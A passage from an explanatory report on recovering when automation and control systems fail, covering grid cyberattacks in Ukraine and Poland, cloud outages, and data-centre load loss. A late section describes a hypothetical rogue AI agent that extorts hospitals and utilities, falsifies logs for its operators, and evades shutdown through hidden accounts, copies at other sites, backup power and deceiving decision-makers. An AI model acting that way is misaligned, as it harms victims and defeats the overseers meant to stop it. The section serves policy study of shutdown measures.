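Customers' phone calls can partly replace the operators' screens, because callers report which streets have lost power. The attackers flooded call centres with thousands of automated calls. E-ISAC and SANS think the main aim was to frustrate customers, but Kyivoblenergo, one of the companies, said the calls slowed its response because it could no longer learn where the outages were.

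E-ISAC and SANS conclude that loss of control caused the blackout and that loss of view only delayed the repair. The attackers prolonged the loss of control by corrupting the software in small converters that carried commands from the network to substation equipment. The manufacturer could not repair the converters, and even with clean computers, dispatchers could not have sent commands to the breakers connected to them.

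### Going back to manual

The companies then took their control systems offline, giving up whatever view they still had, and sent technicians to the substations. Whitehead and colleagues say this was the only way to restore power. That makes sense, because intruders who were still connected could have reopened a breaker minutes after a technician closed it by hand. CISA advises companies to plan for this situation by assuming that the control system is actively working against safe operation.

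Crews restored power within about six hours. Kyivoblenergo reported that its 30 affected substations were disconnected for three hours. Power returned soon enough to prevent serious harm, partly because the day was unusually mild, with highs above 10°C in much of the country, and hospitals had generators. In a hard frost, the outage would have caused harm sooner.

Full automation took much longer to return. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints. Idaho National Laboratory says they were running substations by hand because they could not operate the breakers remotely. Sobczak and Behr add that the companies could not trust their networks enough to resume normal operation. Confirming that an intruder has left a network is harder than replacing a converter, which is fairly simple.

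### Thirty farms that kept generating

A Polish wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a small, usually unstaffed substation. A controller there sends readings to the regional distribution company and relays its commands. On 29 December 2025, attackers wrecked these controllers, and the distribution companies lost contact with the farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, says the attackers often logged in with passwords that nobody had changed since installation. In a later alert, which CyberScoop quotes, CISA called the lost contact a loss of view and control.

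Generation continued in Poland because the wrecked controllers handled remote supervision, and the turbines and solar panels could run without it. The breakers stayed in their last position, which was closed. In Ukraine, the attackers had opened the breakers before destroying the links, so the same default prolonged the outage.

Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a blackout. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing one for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska says the attack on the farms did not affect the stability of the national grid, and that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have affected it at that time either.

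The two claims may concern different targets. The minister's figure is close to the number of customers that a large combined heat and power plant supplies with heat, and the attackers also tried to disable that plant that day. Security software at the plant stopped a data-wiping program that had already started on more than 100 computers.

CERT Polska's assessment is more detailed and probably more reliable about the farms. But CERT Polska also warns that the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation. The default that protected the farms when they lost contact could not have protected them from an intruder who switched them off first.

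### When staying put is dangerous

A grid must match supply to demand at every moment. The Polish attack came during a cold snap, when the greater danger is too little power, so it helped that the wind and solar farms kept running. On a sunny spring holiday with factories closed, the greater danger may be too much power, and farms that kept running could add to it.

Suppose a district uses 400 megawatts at midday. Solar farms that have lost contact with the control room supply 300, and a gas plant that still responds to commands supplies 100. If demand falls to 250, operators can turn off the gas plant and still have 50 megawatts too many. Lines to other districts may be able to carry the surplus. If they can't, lines overload or the voltage rises until protective equipment disconnects something, unless a crew reaches a solar farm and switches it off first.

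A farm that keeps running without its operators also needs local protection. Protective relays detect a short circuit and open a breaker in a fraction of a second, without help from a control room. In two cases in Poland, the attackers deleted files that these relays needed, and the relays shut down and would not restart. A farm without working relays can appear healthy because it is still producing power. If a line then fell to the ground and no other relay covered it, the farm could keep feeding current into the fault.

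Alternatively, a farm could shut down whenever it loses contact. That would deal with the surplus, but it would let an attacker turn off generation by cutting communications. Losing thirty farms would not have mattered to Poland's grid that day, though losing several hundred might have.

A better default is for each farm to measure the voltage and frequency at its own connection and reduce its output if either gets too high. This works without a network, but only if the attacker has not altered the local controller. The measurements also cannot show whether a repair crew is working on the line outside, so somebody still has to open a breaker and lock it open to protect the crew.

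### The heat plant that did stop

On the morning of the Polish attacks, intruders stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reported this and corrected the public account of the previous seven months, which was that the attacks had interrupted no energy production.

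The staff reported that the intruders had put the controllers into stop mode and set passwords that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. Stopping is normally the safe state for a turbine, but people who need heat in a freezing week need the plant to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps running after a fault. If it stops, how much time they have depends on how fast the buildings cool.

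Staff began recovering the equipment at about 7:30, roughly half an hour after the disruption. They reset the controllers to their factory settings, which removed the intruders' passwords, and loaded saved copies of the control programs. No customer lost heat or electricity. The intruders remained in the network until about 10:10, so they might have been able to stop the controllers again.

The recovery worked because the staff could get to the controllers and had usable backups. Without a backup, a factory reset would have left them with a controller they could command but no program for it to run. The reset erased the controllers' logs, which investigators later wanted. Putting the restart first was reasonable because homes needed heat, but a plant that can copy the logs before a reset should do so.

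The plant's staff did not know they were under attack. Maintenance was under way, and they first blamed a contractor's mistake. They reported the event only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other incidents that day. As with the unexplained shutdown in Saudi Arabia, treating the trip as an ordinary fault could have left the intruders' route open.

That route ran through a wind farm. The distribution company reached its remote sites over a private mobile data network, and a setting let any device on it contact any other. The wind farm and the heat plant had no other connection, but the shared network made a common-cause failure possible. CERT Polska found that the setting was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It recommends that plant operators who cannot check such a network's security themselves trust it no more than the internet.

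In July 2026, Russia's Federal Security Service was formally blamed for the main attacks, according to The Record. CERT Polska does not say in its follow-up who attacked the smaller plant.

### Whether older grids recover faster

After the Ukrainian blackout, some American experts concluded that old equipment had helped restore power. Substations there still had manual controls from the Soviet era, and crews knew where to drive, E&E News reported in 2016. Michael Assante of SANS and two colleagues had already argued for putting more people and non-programmable backups at the most important points of the grid. One of them remembered an employee who slept at a substation and would change a setting when told to. Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, said the industry could still run the grid manually because "We used to do it."

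The Ukrainian evidence supports keeping manual controls alongside automation, rather than avoiding automation. E-ISAC and SANS think the three companies were attractive targets because their grids were automated enough for someone to open many breakers remotely. The companies recovered quickly because they had kept the manual controls when they added the automation. A grid with no remote control might have escaped this attack, but its crews would have to drive to every substation after an ordinary storm.

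The 2015 attack in Ukraine was also a fairly easy test of manual recovery. The companies lost a little over 130 megawatts, and the attackers did no major damage to the power equipment. If they had wrecked transformers, operating breakers by hand would not have helped much. The heat plant in Poland recovered using thoroughly modern equipment, because someone had saved copies of its programs.

Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, warned that manual control is harder for a utility spread across several states than for one in a small region. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyber defences was "a step backward". Thomas has a point, since the attackers exploited basic weaknesses in both cases. A second login check in Ukraine and new passwords in Poland would have cost far less than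 staffing substations.

But those measures only make an intrusion less likely. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents US utilities, answered this kind of argument by saying that no protection works all the time. A manual backup is worth having mainly at substations where a long outage would be dangerous, such as those supplying hospitals or water pumps.

### What it takes to switch a grid by hand

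The first requirement is enough people to operate the substations by hand. Suppose a utility has 50 substations and a crew needs 45 minutes to drive to each one and switch it. One crew can restore eight in six hours, so the utility needs seven crews to restore all 50 in that time. Running the system manually for weeks takes many more people. The utility would need about 210 people, each working 40 hours a week, to keep one person at every substation around the clock. It can borrow staff from neighbouring utilities, but perhaps not if the attackers have hit them too.

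The crews also need vehicles, fuel and mechanical keys, since card readers may be down too. Inside, they must have a local switch or handle that bypasses the damaged equipment. The breaker needs energy to move, usually from a spring or a battery, and a battery may run down during a long blackout.

Then somebody has to coordinate the switching. If a technician closes a breaker while colleagues are repairing the line, the current could kill them. Reconnecting too many customers at once can overload a line and cause another outage. Crews need an agreed switching order, up-to-date paper diagrams and a radio or telephone that works without the company's network. In Ukraine, the attackers cut the backup power to one company's telephone exchange. E-ISAC and SANS recommend separate communications for essential work, and plans for running parts of the grid as independent islands until the rest is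 ready.

They also want companies to rehearse cutting off remote access quickly. This is hard for a dispatcher to decide because it means losing the control screens during a blackout. In Ukraine, staff first tried disabling one account and lost time when the intruders used another. A rule letting the dispatcher on duty disconnect the control system without waiting for a manager would save some of that time.

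It is hard to tell how many utilities could do all this today, because public figures on crew numbers and manual drills are scarce. A 2016 review of nine American utilities found that all had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. It did not establish what would happen if the control systems were also unavailable, so FERC and NERC (2017), the federal energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability standards, studied that question. Their report recommended ways to speed up restoration without the usual control systems, according to a summary by the law firm Van Ness Feldman (2017). Such plans are necessary, but they do not show that a crew can carry them out during a winter blackout.

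### What AI could do to manual skill

In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse a decision. They compare AI's spread to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

This is a prediction, and measurements of how fast grid operators lose their skills would strengthen it. The mechanism is plausible, though, and does not require AI, as the Fukushima crew's inexperience with the isolation condenser showed. Conventional automation already does much of the routine switching that grid crews once did. AI could also take over decisions from dispatchers, who still practise their judgement when they decide which line to switch off for repairs or how to reroute power around a fault.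 If an AI system made those choices and a person only approved them, the person might have little idea what to do when the system went down.

Training can repair some of this. Dispatchers can practise on a simulator, and an AI system could generate more varied emergencies for them than an instructor has time to write. A company could also run one district by hand for a day each season, in mild weather, with the automation ready to take over. The drill might cause an outage, but it would reveal seized handles, missing keys and diagrams that no longer match the substation.

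Training does not help if a utility no longer has the crews. A utility that uses AI to run its grid with half the field staff may perform better on every normal day but be unable to reach 50 substations in six hours. Its accounts show the savings every year, but the shortage of crews becomes apparent only in an emergency. Before cutting crews or removing hand controls, a utility should therefore time a full manual restoration and compare the result with how long its most vulnerable customers can go without power.

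## The Facebook outage of 2021: automation that blocked its own repair

On 4 October 2021, a mistake in routine maintenance cut Facebook's engineers off from their equipment, as attackers have done to grid operators in Ukraine and Poland. According to Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022), Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours, largely because the mistake also disabled the tools for correcting it.

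### A maintenance command and a faulty check

Facebook keeps its data in large data centres. Smaller facilities connect these to the public internet, and a private fibre network called the backbone links all the sites. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest small facility and then over the backbone to a data centre.

Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a cable or update a router, a device that directs traffic. Facebook (2021) explained the day after the outage that one of these jobs included a command meant to assess available capacity worldwide. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. A checking tool should have stopped it, but the tool had a bug.

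Facebook has not published the command or details of the bug, and a company spokesman had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, so it is hard to tell whether better testing would have found the bug before the outage.

The equipment that receives a command could run a second check. A Google book on secure and reliable systems describes such a check for the lists of cancelled digital keys that machines use to decide whom to trust. A bad list could cancel every machine's key and lock everyone out, so the book suggests that each machine reject any list that cancels its own key. A list cancelling all the keys would then have no effect. Similarly, a router could refuse a command that would cut its last connection. Staff would need a way to confirm the command, because maintenance sometimes requires cutting that connection.

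### Name servers that withdrew themselves

The small facilities also house Facebook's name servers, which are part of the domain name system (DNS). DNS translates names such as facebook.com into numeric addresses. Other networks find the name servers through route announcements sent using the border gateway protocol (BGP). Facebook had programmed each name server to withdraw its announcements if it could not reach the data centres.

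This default makes sense when a single site loses its connection. Suppose a company has 20 such sites and a digger cuts the cable to one. That site withdraws, and users go to the other 19. On 4 October every site lost the backbone at once, so they all withdrew and users had nowhere else to go. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

The apps would have failed anyway because the data centres were disconnected. The withdrawal made the outage total by also removing Facebook's domain names from the internet, and many of the company's repair tools relied on those names.

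One remedy is to limit how many sites can withdraw automatically. Sites that have lost the backbone may be unable to tell how many others have withdrawn, so the simplest version is to choose a few that never withdraw. If one of those sites failed by itself, some users would get poor service until staff intervened, but that seems a minor drawback compared with losing the names altogether.

### Why engineers had to go to the data centres

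The engineers could not log in remotely because the network they normally used was down. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate way to manage equipment when the main network fails, was down too, and the company did not explain why. In an outage at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, the out-of-band network depended on the main one, according to the Internet Society. Engineers there also had to go to the equipment in person.

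Facebook then sent people to its data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the company designs its routers to be difficult to modify even with physical access. Staff needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could start work.

Press reports added that door badges had failed. A New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald reported that some employees could not enter buildings and conference rooms, and that security engineers could not get to server areas. An unnamed source in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Facebook begins recovery after major outage kicks users offline* also described badge problems at offices. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021), a network engineer's blog post, repeats a claim that somebody needed an angle grinder to reach the routers.

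Facebook's account mentions neither badges nor an angle grinder. The badge failures are plausible, since more than one news organization reported them, but those reports are mostly about offices, so they are weak evidence that badge failures delayed the repair at the data centres.

After engineers restored the backbone, they still could not let all the traffic back at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. A sudden return to normal could have set off new crashes and endangered the electrical systems and the caches, which hold copies of frequently used data.

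Engineers therefore increased the load gradually, and this went smoothly. They had practised it in "storm" drills, in which the company takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

### Where the repair relied on the broken network

Engineers call this kind of problem a circular dependency: one system needs a second in order to work, and the second needs the first. At Facebook, one such loop looked like this:

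repair the backbone → diagnostic tools → DNS → route announcements → working backbone

The table follows the whole repair and marks the steps that relied on the thing being repaired.

| Step | What it needed | Relied on the broken network? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the fault | Internal tools that used DNS | **Yes** |
| Coordinate the response | Workplace, the company's messaging tool | **Yes**, for at least some staff |
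| Log in to the routers | The normal network | **Yes** |
| Log in by another route | Out-of-band access | **Probably**; it failed too, for unpublished reasons |
| Travel to the data centre | Transport | No |
| Enter the building | Secure access procedures | Unclear; the company did not mention badges |
| Change the routers | Permission to modify protected hardware | Unclear; slow by design |
| Restore the load | Practised staff and a gradual restart | No |

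The first step that clearly did not need the backbone was the journey to the site.

### Google Cloud, June 2019

Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, had a similar problem on 2 June 2019. An automated system was stopping programs at one location to prepare it for maintenance. Two wrong settings and a bug caused it to also stop the software that controlled the network in several other locations, according to Google Cloud (2019).

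Google had designed the network to keep running for a while without the control software, which it calls "fail static". This fail-as-is default worked for a few minutes. Then routes between the affected locations disappeared, and whole regions lost more than half of their network capacity, according to a shorter account from Google Cloud.

Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their repair tools competed with everyone else's traffic for the remaining capacity. The backup plans included sending engineers to secure facilities and giving less important traffic lower priority, both of which took time. The engineers found the cause and halted the automation 76 minutes after the incident began.

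They then discovered that the configuration data had been lost along with the control software, and they had to rebuild the data and send it out again. Full service returned at 16:10, almost four and a half hours after the start. In three regions, customers' private connections took another 20 minutes. The software managing them had entered a fail-safe state to protect existing connections from incorrect changes, and staff had to take the software out of that state.

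Google planned to keep a copy of the configuration at each location, which it expected to cut recovery time by a factor of ten. If that applied to the three hours after the diagnosis, they would shrink to about 20 minutes. Since the diagnosis took 76 minutes, the network would still have had to run without its control software for about an hour and a half. Google also promised to lengthen the "fail static" period, which would have helped with the diagnosis too, because the tools would have had an uncongested network.

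### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also rents out computing power. In October 2025 its automation deleted the address of its DynamoDB database service in northern Virginia, which many other AWS services depended on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two kinds of program that maintained the address. A Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three Enactors, running independently in different places, each put the latest plan into effect. They failed through an unlucky sequence:

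1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its old plan, overwriting the newer one. It did not repeat its check.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left the address record empty.

With the active plan gone, none of the Enactors could apply another one. All three worked on the same record, so corrupting it was a common-cause failure.

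People had to correct the record by hand. They identified the problem after 50 minutes, repaired important internal tools with temporary fixes, and restored the address information about two and a half hours after the failure.

The restart caused more trouble. Software that managed the physical servers tried to re-establish contact with all of them, but there were so many that attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted the software selectively. As at Facebook, they had to bring the load back slowly. The event lasted more than 14 hours.

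### Automation that undoes or outruns a correction

Later that morning, AWS's automatic health checks began to fail on working equipment because new machines had joined before their network settings arrived. The automation took the equipment out of service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and then removed capacity on a larger scale. Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off the automatic removal. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity the checks can remove, the kind of limit Facebook's name servers lacked.

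Other automation is designed to reverse people's changes. The Google book describes software that compares each machine's files with an approved version and repairs any difference, including changes made outside the normal tools. This is valuable against intruders, but it could also undo an engineer's emergency fix.

In December 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, had a fault that spread too fast for the usual correction to work. According to *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026), a configuration change caused routing errors in every region. Reversing the change did not help because the routing was already inconsistent. Staff disabled self-healing systems to prevent more damage and turned the power off and on at data centres.

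In these outages, engineers stopped some of the automation as part of the repair or as a precaution during it. People therefore need an off switch that does not depend on the automation it stops. A scheduler is the software that starts and stops programs in a data centre. At Meta, a faulty update once made a scheduler shut down a service that the scheduler needed. Engineers could not reverse the update in the normal way because doing so required the scheduler.

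They recovered with a tool that starts programs without the scheduler, as *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) explains. Meta had released the update in stages, so it affected only one data centre and most users saw a short outage.

Meta now uses AI agents to investigate incidents and propose fixes, which engineers usually have to approve. The median time from detecting a problem to containing it has fallen from about 9.5 hours to 3.8, although the agents' first explanation is right only about 40 percent of the time. Mitra argues that an agent would have linked the 2024 outage to its cause in under a minute. That is plausible if the agent can still get its data. But it reads measurements and logs through other systems, so a failure like the one in 2021 could cut off both the agent and the engineers.

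### What an emergency access route needs

The first requirement is a separate network that reaches essential equipment without using the main network's cables, routers or name servers. Staff also need the equipment's numeric addresses, and Meta has been changing its tools to accept them. Elegant Network's *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On* warns that these separate, or out-of-band, networks do not solve every problem. They need their own maintenance, and a hidden link to the main network may go unnoticed for years. A company can check for such a link by disconnecting the main network at a single site and trying to log in.

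Separate credentials matter just as much. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025. An automatic update to a machine-learning bot detector triggered the first. In both outages, security systems blocked staff from using tools they needed, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). In the first, many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. Cloudflare has since built backup authorization for 18 key services.

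Customers also need their own emergency access. During the AWS outage, many could not sign in for over an hour and a half, or open a support case for almost three hours. Google Cloud lists last-resort access first among the steps it recommends to customers preparing for outages.

The programs, settings and instructions for a repair should be stored locally, where staff can use them when everything else is down. Even local copies may have hidden dependencies. Meta (2022) built a test environment called BellJar in which almost everything is broken, and engineers restore only the services they believe a recovery needs. The tests showed that permission checks had made emergency tools depend on the company's web front end, and that a routine programming-language upgrade had made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Meta can rerun the tests before each release, which matters because software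 changes constantly.

Finally, people have to rehearse. Cloudflare held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026, and Meta's web team has mandatory drills. Meta also cuts the power to entire regions without preparing them first. Meta (2026) reports that while preparing for such losses, it found that a shutdown signal also stopped the software that was sending it, so some programs never received the signal. The company ran the tests on new and duplicate regions before risking a large one. A smaller operator could begin with one building.

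### The risk of a back door

An emergency route gives attackers another way in. The Google book warns that special accounts exempt from the normal controls are very attractive targets. In Ukraine, the intruders got in through the companies' own remote access. Santosh Janardhan, who wrote Facebook's report on the outage, accepted that tight security had slowed the repair but thought the better day-to-day protection was worth the delay.

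A separate route can still be as secure as the main one. A system that lets everyone in when it cannot reach the server that checks credentials is dangerous, because an attacker could get in by causing an outage. Google recommends that machines keep a local copy of the list of cancelled credentials and keep applying it during an outage. If the copy is old, someone dismissed that morning might still get in, but this is a much smaller risk than admitting everyone.

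The emergency route can also require steps that are hard to do remotely, such as using a physical key from a safe or having a colleague in the building approve the login. An alarm can sound whenever somebody uses the route. These measures take time, and if access is too restricted, staff can't use the route to make repairs. Cloudflare's earlier emergency routes proved inadequate because they were open to only a handful of people and gave access to few tools.

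The acceptable delay depends on how soon harm would occur. Janardhan's judgement is reasonable for a social network, where people mostly lost money and contact with each other during the six hours offline. One Irish clothing seller told the New York Times that the outage was costing thousands in sales. If the same network controlled the cooling of a chemical vessel that could burst within minutes, engineers would not have time to drive to the site. The emergency control would already have to be beside the vessel, along with someone allowed to use it.

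## Data centres on backup power: disconnection that grid operators could not command

It was reasonable for any one of Facebook's name servers to withdraw, but they caused trouble by all withdrawing together. Data centres in northern Virginia have caused a similar problem for the power grid. When the grid supply falters, a data centre switches to its own batteries and generators to keep its computers running, so it is fail-operational. On 10 July 2024, so many switched at once that the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the grid's operators had no way to order that demand back.

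### Six dips in 82 seconds

The *Incident Review* by NERC, the grid-standards body, traces the event to a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges. The arrester failed at about seven in the evening and short-circuited a 230-kilovolt line. Protective equipment disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second and then tried to reconnect it. Trying to reconnect is normal because many faults on overhead lines, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves.

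This fault was permanent, so every attempt to re-energise the line caused another short circuit. Three attempts were made from each end. The first attempts from the two ends coincided and the other four happened separately, which gave six faults in all, counting the original one. During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

Computers cannot run on so little voltage, even briefly. Data centres therefore have uninterruptible power supplies, which take over at once. NERC found three kinds of behaviour in Virginia:

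- **Batteries** carry the computers through the dip and hand them back to the grid when the voltage recovers.
- **Flywheel systems** use a spinning mass to supply power while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.
- **Counting schemes**, which owners can add to a battery system, keep track of the dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until a person reconnects it.

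The last column of this table applies the typical setting to the times NERC recorded.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration in milliseconds | Dips within the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | **3** |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | **4** |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this three-dip scheme "3 strikes you're out".

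The scheme is reasonable for a single data centre. Its batteries last only long enough to start the generators, and several dips in quick succession may mean that worse is coming. Requiring a person to reconnect the site also stops it from switching back and forth between the grid and backup power. But the counter registers only dips, so it cannot distinguish six dips caused by one broken line from six caused by a failing grid.

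NERC advises grid companies to consider sensitive customers when they set the timing of reconnection attempts. In this case, making the second and third rounds of attempts 45 seconds later might have prevented the disconnection, because no minute would have contained more than two dips. But customers would then wait longer for a line whose fault had already cleared. Settings also vary between data centres, so no single delay would suit them all.

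### What the control room could see and command

When demand suddenly drops, generators carry less load and speed up, which raises the grid's frequency. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In the 2024 incident, the frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7 percent above its nominal level, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

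Neither figure was dangerous. NERC was worried because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station but not of this much demand.

The operators could see the drop on their screens, and their own equipment responded to commands, so they had not suffered a loss of view or a loss of control in the usual sense. However, the data centres' switches, not utility equipment, had disconnected the load, and investigators had to ask the owners why. The owners might not have noticed a problem themselves because, according to POWER Magazine, a data centre's own event log doesn't show the effects on the grid as a fault.

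The load also needs to return gradually. If 1,260 megawatts returned at once, generation would suddenly fall short by that amount. At 50 megawatts a minute, the return would take about 25 minutes, which gives power stations time to increase their output. NERC recommends that grid companies write such rates into their agreements with large customers. Reconnection caused no significant trouble in 2024, but it depended on separate decisions by staff at the data centres.

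### A larger repeat in July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, lost about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand, nearly 4 percent of its total load at the time. This was PJM's largest event of this kind up to then.

Data centres disconnected in two waves, according to preliminary findings by Dominion Energy, the local utility. The first wave took 2,970 megawatts of demand off the grid, which raised the voltage. Other data centres reacted to the high voltage by disconnecting another 1,099 megawatts. The two figures add up to more than the total, and PJM does not explain the difference. The second wave is more worrying because it means that sites disconnecting to protect themselves can create a disturbance that causes others to disconnect.

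PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, against the 30 that NERC allows. Operators coped again, this time with a loss two and a half times as large. They might find it harder when demand is low because, as POWER Magazine points out, generators already running at their minimum cannot reduce their output further.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the grid had cleared the fault normally and the data centres were disconnecting too early. Wind and solar farms once had a similar problem because their electronics were set to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019.

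### Rules for large customers

Regulators' preferred remedy is a ride-through requirement, which obliges equipment to stay connected, or reconnect promptly, when voltage or frequency briefly leaves its normal range. A battery system can meet this requirement without exposing the computers to the disturbance. Owners would mainly lose some freedom to disconnect from the grid as a precaution.

Progress on standards has been slow. NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the first event. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest one, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. Until then, data centres had not been subject to NERC's standards. In October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards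 cover computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

This first set of NERC standards will not include the central rule, a minimum ride-through requirement, according to PJM, which said in August that one should follow in 2027. Texas has moved faster. According to Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, the first sites built to the state's new ride-through standard were about to open in November. Cooper, who runs the energy company ON.energy, takes this as proof that firm rules protect the grid without slowing construction. The sites have not yet gone through a real fault, so they support only the claim about construction.

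Meanwhile, the federal government has given grid operators the power to move data centres off the grid when electricity is short. Between May and July 2026, the Energy Department issued six emergency authorizations, some of them extensions, to PJM and the Southwest Power Pool. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that these let the operators make data centres switch to their own generators, though neither operator had yet needed to. A Texas law directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting large users in grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*.

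Switching to backup can therefore help the grid or endanger it, depending on whether supply is short and whether grid operators have been warned. Operators who order the transfer can prepare for it, for instance by turning generators down as demand falls. In Virginia, they had no warning before the transfer began.

### Cutting the power to a dangerous AI system

Backup power creates a different problem if the authorities want the computers to stop. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether US officials could cut off electricity to halt an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

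One example is a moderately dangerous AI agent. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems and utilities, and extracts payments from them. It gives the firm falsified logs, so nobody there notices anything wrong. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version.

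The authors chose this case because in a catastrophe officials might ignore the legal obstacles. They rank cutting the grid connection last of six possible responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or no one is watching closely |
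| Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the data centre | Many private parties must act, and one missed connection is enough |
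| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent moves abroad |

A capable system could deliberately cause several of these failures, for instance by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown. The failures are therefore not independent, so adding more steps to the list helps less than it seems to.

The paper identifies five ways a power cut could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

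Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent could be at any of many smaller, less conspicuous sites, and may be at several at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no single plug to pull". Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and order the cut.

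In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The Virginia transfers are evidence of the same ability on a large scale, since data centres using 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours in 2024. If a site holds a day's fuel, opening the utility's breaker gives the agent up to a day's notice that somebody is trying to stop it.

Electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting a customer because its computers are harming people elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). A court might eventually order the disconnection, but a rogue AI agent could copy itself in the meantime. The Energy Department's emergency authorizations would not help, because they address electricity shortages by directing data centres to start their backup generators, which would keep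 the agent running.

A utility dispatcher could plausibly open the breaker to a single site in seconds, and might well do so if hospitals were failing, leaving the legal questions for later. This still would not stop the computers, for the reason just given. If the agent occupied ten sites of 150 megawatts each, disconnecting them all at once would also cause a loss of load as large as the one in 2024, so the grid operator would need some warning.

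Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 to give the authorities clearer powers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks even who should decide remains unclear, along with what a switch would shut off and when its use would be justified.

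### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms already have a button that cuts off backup power, usually near an exit and marked "emergency power off". Pressing it cuts the supply to the room's computers and their air conditioning and disconnects the batteries. In machinery terms, this is a category 0 stop, which cuts power without an orderly shutdown first.

The button is there in case of fire. Firefighters usually cut a building's mains supply before spraying water, but batteries in a computer room would keep the equipment live and could electrocute them. Air conditioning can also spread smoke and feed the flames.

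The US National Electrical Code requires a means of disconnection in rooms wired under its special article for information technology equipment. The article is optional, and owners who use it get easier rules for cabling, particularly under raised floors, in return for taking precautions that include the means of disconnection. Owners who follow the ordinary wiring rules can usually leave it out. The code also exempts some critical systems if trained staff are always available and the room has suitable fire protection.

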